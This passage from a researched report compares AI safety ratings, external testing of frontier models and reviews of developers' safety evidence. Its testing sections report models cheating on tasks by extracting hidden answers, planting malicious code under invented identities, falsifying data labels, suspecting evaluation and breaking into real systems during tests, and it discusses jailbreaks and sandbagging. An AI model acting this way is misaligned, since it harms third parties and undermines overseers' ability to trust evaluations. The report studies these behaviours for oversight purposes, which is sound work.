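SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Such a company would score 54% across all 65 criteria, three times the median. For example, on the governance criterion of having a senior executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 0%. On having a committee that advises on risk, Anthropic scored 10% and OpenAI 90%. If these were the only criteria and had equal weight, Anthropic would average 42.5% and OpenAI 45%, but a company that copied the better provision on each would score 82.5%.

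This suggests that most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal without inventing anything, especially on governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median is 20%. On risk analysis, the composite scores only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept, so there is no good example to copy.

The composite may still overstate what the leading companies would agree to. On 16 of the criteria, the best provision came from a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A company whose models are well behind the frontier can easily promise strict measures, because it may never have to carry them out.

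### Where the ratings disagree

Five companies appear in all three ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI's framework study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 16% |

All three ratings rank Anthropic first and xAI last of the five developers. They differ most on Google, which ranks third in the AI Safety Index, second in Stanford's and fourth in SaferAI's.

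Google ranks above OpenAI in Stanford's index because a third of the points concern the inputs used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. OpenAI earned at most three of those 34 points. It earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and tests for them, against Google's 20%, but only five indicators cover that subject. The Future of Life Institute's experts hardly consider training data or computing power. They grade risk assessment as a separate domain, and two of them singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its tests.

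Meta scores slightly higher than Google in SaferAI's study because its framework describes specific ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe and makes detailed promises about monitoring after release. Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, for example by allowing updates to a safety argument only "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts Google's safety research and tests, which SaferAI deliberately excluded. A company can do good research and write a vague policy, so both results may be fair.

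The agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks because the ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, although its own experts do the scoring. All three raters also depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. Their results are good evidence that Anthropic documents its safety practices more fully than the other four developers, but much weaker evidence about whose models are safest.

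### Silence or poor practice?

If one company runs careful biology tests on its models but publishes nothing about them, and another runs no tests, raters who rely on public documents would give both the same failing grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts sometimes disagree about how to interpret missing evidence. When they considered how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

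In Stanford's ratings, the seven companies that prepared their own transparency reports averaged 54 points, while the six that left the work to Stanford's researchers averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from information that only the companies had. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that outsiders can check easily, such as whether a company has released its model's weights or a log of changes. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others 3.5. Because this gap is proportionally smaller, the companies that didn't write reports are probably more secretive, but by less than the overall scores suggest.

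Companies' silence about how they protect their models from theft may also have been misleading. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing about keeping them. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed their protective measures, some for the first time. The two groups of companies differ, and a few companies may have introduced the measures in between, but some probably already had them and hadn't said so.

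Raters can also be too generous. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. SaferAI similarly gives credit for promises that companies may not keep. It gave xAI 75% for its written commitment to publish information about risks, even though xAI had promised in its framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card.

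Chinese companies are also difficult to grade because they may give officials information that they never publish. The state requires them to register algorithms and assess security before release. The institute gives its experts a guide to Chinese rules so that they do not judge these companies by Western practice alone, but the experts cannot tell from the guide whether a particular company follows those rules.

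Mistral objects to the index's approach, telling Axios that it penalises companies that release their models' weights, because businesses that download such models choose their own safety controls. The objection has some merit, since Mistral cannot know which filters a customer will add. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. In Stanford's index, the five developers whose main models had open weights scored higher on average than the other eight. Mistral scored 18, and the model Stanford assessed, Medium 3, did not have open weights. Mistral also had a chance to explain itself to the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, said the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

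#### Disclosure as a duty

The raters' best reply is that companies ought to disclose these things, so failing to do so deserves a low mark in itself. SaferAI says it chose practices that it believes companies should document publicly. A framework exists partly so that outsiders can check whether a company keeps its commitments, and they cannot do this if the commitments are private. Detailed commitments may expose a company to lawsuits, but SaferAI regards that exposure as part of being accountable.

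Some of the reasons companies give for keeping information private are better than others. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic told Stanford's team that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. For instance, it argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details about training data could help people who want to corrupt that data, though neither argument would justify hiding a whistleblowing policy.

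The raters' reply works well for Stanford and SaferAI, because they claim only to measure disclosure and written commitments. It works less well for a general safety grade. Northlake may deserve an F for secrecy, but a customer choosing between Northlake and Eastmere would still want to know which had tested its models.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute says in its summary of the 2026 edition that it intends its index to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. The scores from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions show only slight signs that this pressure is working.

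| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |
| Average of the seven companies in all three editions | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

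DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. The company may have changed that much, but it is at least as likely that the experts interpreted limited evidence differently each time. The panel also gained a new member in 2026, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

Those additions cannot explain xAI's fall, because both belong to the domain on current harms, where xAI already had an F. Its grades dropped in four other domains, with the largest falls in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, which counts against a company directly and leaves the expert panel with less evidence. Some of the decline may reflect reduced cooperation with the raters, though the panel also found serious gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

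Meta's rise from D to D+ looks more like real improvement. The company published a fuller framework and ran more tests, both internally and with outsiders. But legal deadlines were approaching in the European Union and the United States at the same time, and these probably influenced Meta more than the prospect of a slightly higher grade.

#### Stanford's changing yardstick

The transparency index has run since 2023. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 41, but the method changed in both intervals, so the averages alone don't show progress followed by decline.

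In 2023, the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024, they invited companies to write reports, which disclosed new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from the invitation, though the new disclosures were still useful to the public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, together with other measures, drives improvements in transparency, which seems right for companies willing to take part.

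Part of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in the companies scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index with an average score under 22. For the nine companies scored in both years, the changes that Stanford CRFM published imply an average fall of only five or six points. Of these, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Even those five or six points may not show greater secrecy, because the indicators changed too. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified and nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM planned from the start to revise the indicators as AI developed. This keeps the index relevant, but means a company could lose points while disclosing as much as before.

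The strongest evidence that disclosure declined is that companies stopped publishing specific facts, which a change in the scoring cannot explain. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Neither company gave the equivalent information for its newer model in 2025. Meta described the behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but did not do so for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples and do not say how common such reversals were.

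Companies have also become less willing to help. A much smaller share of those that Stanford contacted submitted reports in 2025 than in 2024, and all seven that did so had taken part before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so. The Future of Life Institute has had more cooperation, perhaps because its survey has 35 questions while Stanford's report covers 100 indicators. Tegmark, who runs the institute, told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, but that the survey now affects discussions inside companies. His role gives him a stake in that claim, and outsiders cannot check it.

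The influence of ratings is clearest in what companies disclose. IBM's answers in 2025 closely followed the format of Stanford's examples, and IBM disclosed six items that no other company did. Ratings can also influence laws, which may affect even companies that ignore their scores. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

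#### The promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is a harder test of reputational pressure, because a company that keeps it could fall behind its competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original framework to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this framework on 24 February 2026, arguing mainly that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

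In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its experts objected that developers were making their safeguards depend on what competitors did, which could lead all the companies to lower their standards together. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause in principle, provided their main competitors also stopped.

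SaferAI had already found similar changes on a smaller scale in 2025. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them access to certain documents. Google DeepMind had cited a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, then dropped the figure from its next framework. SaferAI compared the wording of successive versions, so these findings do not depend on a new scoring method. Companies may have kept stricter rules internally, but they made it harder for outsiders to tell when they break a commitment.

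Anthropic's change also shows how little a grade can reveal. The company dropped one of the best-known AI safety promises between the December and July editions of the AI Safety Index, and one expert wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. The panel may have felt that other parts of the new framework, such as outside reviews of risk reports, made up for the loss.

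## What do outside testers learn from a model?

Outside testers learn how one version of a model performs on the tests they have time to run. In 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked bystanders' software during simulated hacking exercises. But the developer usually decides which version the testers get, how much of it they see and how long they have. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and considered its reassuring results to be weak evidence. OpenAI published both findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

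### From agreement to publication

An external test usually begins with an agreement about its scope. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not check whether Opus 5.5 crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or assess its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend).

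According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found that the model improved moderately on the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 but, on long tasks, made mistakes that a human specialist would probably avoid. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and said that external testing was consistent with this. That statement is fair, but METR never judged the model against Anthropic's threshold, and a reader could easily think it had.

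The developer then supplies a version of the model, often an early one because training is still under way. AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR had an early version better at AI research than the released model, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An ability missing from that version would probably be missing from the release too. A model that improves after the test is more worrying, because it may gain abilities that no outsider has looked for.

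The agreement also settles whether the safeguards are on, how many queries the testers can send and how much time they have. METR could query Opus 5.5 for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Before publication, the developer usually comments on the results. METR drafted its summary of the Opus 5.5 test, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI had more control over METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report (METR, 2026). Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public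 information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the test as formal oversight, though it considered checks for trade secrets very reasonable.

### What companies say about testers' terms

For the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected what eight companies had said about outside testing. Five had given some details, mostly in answers to the institute's survey.

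| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Does the developer keep records of the tests? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | An early version of the model | No | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | No refusal training, no filters | Not if testers ask and it is technically feasible | Testers, but tests before release need approval |
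| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Filters off | No, unless testers agree to share them | Google's staff write reports internally |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | No refusal training, no filters | No | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | No refusal training, no filters | No | Testers, without approval once the model is out |

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Meta had given no details of this kind.

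Record-keeping matters because a developer that has seen testers' questions can prepare its next model for them. But it also needs to see successful attacks to fix the weaknesses they expose, which is why OpenAI asks the firms that look for ways around its safeguards to submit their attacks. A sensible arrangement would let testers keep their questions private and share only the model's failures.

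On paper, xAI and Z.ai offered some of the most generous terms, although both companies do badly in the institute's ratings. But xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot check its account with them. Google did not name its testers either. It paid them and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of their findings. Z.ai named a tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a Chinese ministry.

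### What more access and time reveal

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, distinguishes three things a developer can give testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. Each increase in model access lets testers find something they would otherwise probably miss.

| What the tester can use | What this adds |
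|---|---|
| Only the public product, after release | Faults that ordinary users could meet. Filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. |
| The model before release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still delay the launch |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a poor answer came from inability or from a refusal |
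| A version without refusal training or filters | A better estimate of the most the model can do |
| Gray-box access, such as word probabilities, filter decisions and further training on the tester's data | More precise results from fewer runs, weak points in the filters, and dormant abilities |
| White-box access to all the inner workings | Hidden behaviour that prompts do not bring out, including some deliberate underperformance |

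Information from the developer helps testers interpret what they see. They can choose better questions if they know which hazardous subjects the training data included, and can notice when their results look wrong if they know the developer's own. During METR's test of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones.

In one to three weeks, testers are mostly limited to tests they already have. In 20 working days, which the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, they can design new tests and repeat the ones that failed. A longer period would suit experimental white-box methods. But during a long test, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the release.

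One kind of access cannot fully make up for a lack of another. A tester with every training document may still miss a hidden trigger that white-box methods would expose, and three days is too little time to read the documents. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine all three kinds of access in their proposed levels. Even the lowest level includes 20 working days, twice what METR had with Opus 5.5.

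In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given testers more than 20 working days. xAI was an exception if its survey answer is accurate. Charnock and colleagues also found that outside testers had not tried white-box access on closed models. Gray-box access was less rare. OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

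### GPT-5.6 Sol: one test, three answers

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good access does not guarantee a clear result. OpenAI let METR query both the final model and a version without safeguards, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and answered questions about its internal practices.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

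| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

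METR did clearly observe the model cheating during the test, but its report records no change that OpenAI made as a result. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, cheated much less in OpenAI's own tests. On a set of very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI built that test after a separate security incident, so METR's work may have had little to do with the improvement.

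### GPT-6 Astra: several testers, different findings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after several outside groups had tested it. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and every tool, so Astra could not harm anyone. In some runs, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It first invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust.

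Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company that uses the model could act on this by stating the limits of every task. AISI could not say how often Astra would do the same outside a test, because the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

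Apollo could read the model's reasoning on two of its three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo could detect such rare behaviour only because OpenAI allowed it a great many queries. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that a tester sees no misbehaviour in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

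If Astra falsifies something with probability *p* = 0.0017 per run, the chance of seeing no falsification in 100 runs is 0.9983^100, or about 84%. A tester with a strict query limit would probably have reported that Astra never falsified anything.

Apollo still doubted that the low rate meant much. About half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting included statements that it might be under evaluation, and three days left little time to investigate. OpenAI's account of the AISI and Apollo tests lists no resulting changes to the model. OpenAI launched Astra with a new system that monitors the model's actions and can pause a conversation, but presents this as an extension of its internal monitoring.

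Developers' own tests sometimes produced more alarming results than outside tests. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they let Astra run with up to 64 helper agents. After 41 hours, it had a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser. Both groups withheld details of their targets, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from time, tools or the choice of software. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category of hacking risk, and someone who had read only Irregular's results could have doubted that decision.

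The search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, had a similar result. Four private firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its internal search, OpenAI also had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, then added protections against them. The two searches may have used different standards of success, but the result fits the view that testers with deeper access find more.

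### With and without safeguards

The argument for testing a model both before and after its developer adds safeguards dates from a time when companies often reported results from only one of the two tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) used four models to illustrate the problem in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

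| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The first test cannot distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 would be more useful than Gemini 1.5 Pro to anyone who got past o1's safeguards, but the second test cannot tell those two models apart. The researchers meant this as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation, and the models are now old, but the reasoning still applies.

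In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were applied, while Anthropic had published only results from before and Google only results from after. Anthropic now publishes both. For Opus 5.5, it used a version with reduced safety training in its tests on covert influence campaigns, and it also reported how well the finished model's safeguards resist attack.

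SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra. It first tested the model with OpenAI's filters off, and Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3%, down from 99%.

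An 82.9% refusal rate leaves 17.1% of harmful requests unrefused. If a user could reword a request and had an independent 17.1% chance each time, five attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.829^5 = 61%

The calculation shows why the results without safeguards still matter when the safeguards work most of the time, even though real attempts are not independent, some of the unrefused answers carry little risk, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps trying.

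"Without safeguards" can also mean different things. SecureBio tested virology on a version that could still refuse, and left the refused questions out of the score. If those were the most dangerous questions, the score mostly reflects the milder ones. SecureBio avoided this problem in a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers by using a version without refusal training. In that test, Astra reached 83% of the original performance.

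### Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic took part in 12 of them. METR produced the other three, all from 2025, without any company's involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

In some respects, testers of open weights have better terms than any in the Future of Life Institute's table. They have white-box access, can run as many queries as their computers allow, and can publish without anyone's approval. The developer never sees their questions. Another group can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a closed model once the company has replaced it. Testers can also train the model further to remove its refusals, which is a realistic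 test because a malicious user could do the same.

But testers cannot learn from the weights what data the developer used, what dangers it found before release, or whether it has a stronger model in-house. They may also underestimate the model if they don't know how to set it up to perform at its best. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a group working without the developer has to rely on public instructions. The results also do not apply to every product built on the model.

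Timing is a more serious limitation. After a bad result for a closed model, the developer can strengthen its filters or withdraw the product, but it is too late for that once people have downloaded a model's weights. Outside testing of an open-weight model is therefore especially valuable before release, when it does require the developer's consent.

### Minimum conditions and reasons to limit access

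The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, testers should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are examining. Where relevant, they should also receive the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's existing test results and any known weaknesses. If customers can train the model further, testers should be able to as well.

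AEF-1's approach is flexible. Testing whether Northlake's Heron model insults people requires much less access than testing whether it can help build a weapon. But AEF-1 does not specify which methods each kind of test requires, so Northlake could insist that a login and three days were enough. A fixed minimum, such as 20 working days, is easier for outsiders to check, though it may be excessive for a small update.

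Developers limit access partly for security. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes about a filter's weak points would help others evade it. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and testers who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Developers also need staff to support the testers, and a long test can delay a release.

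Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a single contact person. Testers can also work through a connection that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. OpenAI's arrangement with the four private firms suggests that at least some gray-box access is practical. White-box access to a closed frontier model is riskier, so developers have better grounds for caution. The release schedule seems a more likely reason for very short tests than security, because a group that OpenAI trusts with a model for three days is probably trustworthy for twenty.

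Developers sometimes withhold a model from a tester without giving a reason. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI but gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. METR tested the model, and Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own view of the risks from automated AI research. Those findings were no substitute for a test by AISI's hacking specialists, and Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, its strongest models yet for cyber tasks. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use third-party assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the choice of tester and test largely to the companies.

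## What can reviewers establish from a developer's own safety evidence?

Reviewers can establish whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions about safety. They can also agree with a conclusion while finding the evidence for it poor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

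### From claims to a verdict

Reviewers start by listing the developer's claims. A conclusion such as "the risk is low" usually depends on several narrower claims, and each needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight such claims in its argument about misalignment.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
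| 2. Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| 3. The models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
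| 7. The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Yes |
| 8. Risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

Next, the reviewers trace each claim to its evidence. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It thinks each piece of evidence makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

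That step works only if the four lines of evidence do not share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines reduce them to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If all four depend on the same misleading test, the odds halve only once, to 1 to 2, and the probability is still 33%.

The reviewers then repeat or question the tests that matter most. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation" because assessors check the developer's results within the developer's own approach. The Forum also names two other functions for outside assessors, "robustness" and "supplementation".

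| Function | What assessors do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Run key tests again with the same prompts and scoring | Dangers that the original tests never covered |
| Confirmation by methodology review | Ask whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure | Mistakes in how the developer ran the test |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Follow the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion | Safeguards that work on paper but not in practice |
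| Robustness | Test the model with methods of their own choosing, or attack its safeguards | Errors in the developer's own tests |
| Supplementation | Design or run tests for which the developer lacks the expertise or staff | Whether the developer's overall conclusion is right |

Replication is most useful for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. If Northlake reports that Heron scored just below its limit for help with biological weapons, slightly different prompts might raise the score above that limit. But replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and exact records of the original test procedure, which developers may be unable or unwilling to share. Methodology review takes fewer resources and helps most before testing starts, when the developer can still change the design. A reviewer might notice, for example, that a biology test measures textbook knowledge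 but not the laboratory skills needed to make a weapon.

Reviewers who can read the full report also need to judge whether its redactions are justified. Northlake would have a good reason to remove instructions for evading its filters. But if it also removed its worst test results, the public version would be more reassuring than the full one, and nobody outside Northlake except the reviewers would know.

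Finally, reviewers should state separately whether they agree with the developer's conclusion and how well the evidence supports it, because the two answers can differ. METR (2026) did this in May for Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

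An invented survey shows how much the sample size matters. Suppose Northlake asks 20 randomly chosen engineers whether Heron could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. If 14% of its engineers actually thought so, the chance of drawing 20 who did not would be

0.86^20 = 5%

Northlake therefore cannot confidently rule out a share as high as 14%. If one of the 20 answers was actually blank, that figure rises only to about 15%. A miscount like Anthropic's may barely change the statistics, but it gives reviewers a reason to check the company's other figures.

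METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. Drawing a conclusion from that lack of reports is reasonable here because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months and its customers would probably have noticed such an ability, although the Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Reviewers of an unreleased model cannot make the same argument.

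Preparing evidence for a review can also expose errors before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. A reviewer who had read only the July disclosure could not have known that an incident was missing.

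### The first reviews

Outside reviews of frontier developers' safety evidence began on a small scale in 2025. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models that August, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods. The timing was sensible because OpenAI could still correct a flawed test. But reviewers who examine only the methods cannot catch mistakes in how a company carries them out.

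Two months later, Anthropic published a full risk argument for outsiders to review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued that this conclusion would also hold for certain future models. They meant the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework.

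For its review of the pilot, METR read the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic review, received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff. It had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. METR could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the facts Anthropic supplied, but it could not fully check those facts.

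METR (2026) had similar access in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR combined this material with its own measurements of the model, so the review included some robustness work as well as confirmation.

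Anthropic also revised the report in response to the review. METR (2026) reviewed both the original version, from 11 February, and a version it received on 3 March, and published an account of how its two reviews differed. Publishing the differences is useful because a company can otherwise correct a weak argument and leave the public thinking the reviewers had approved the original.

### Why Anthropic's risk could be low and its evidence inadequate

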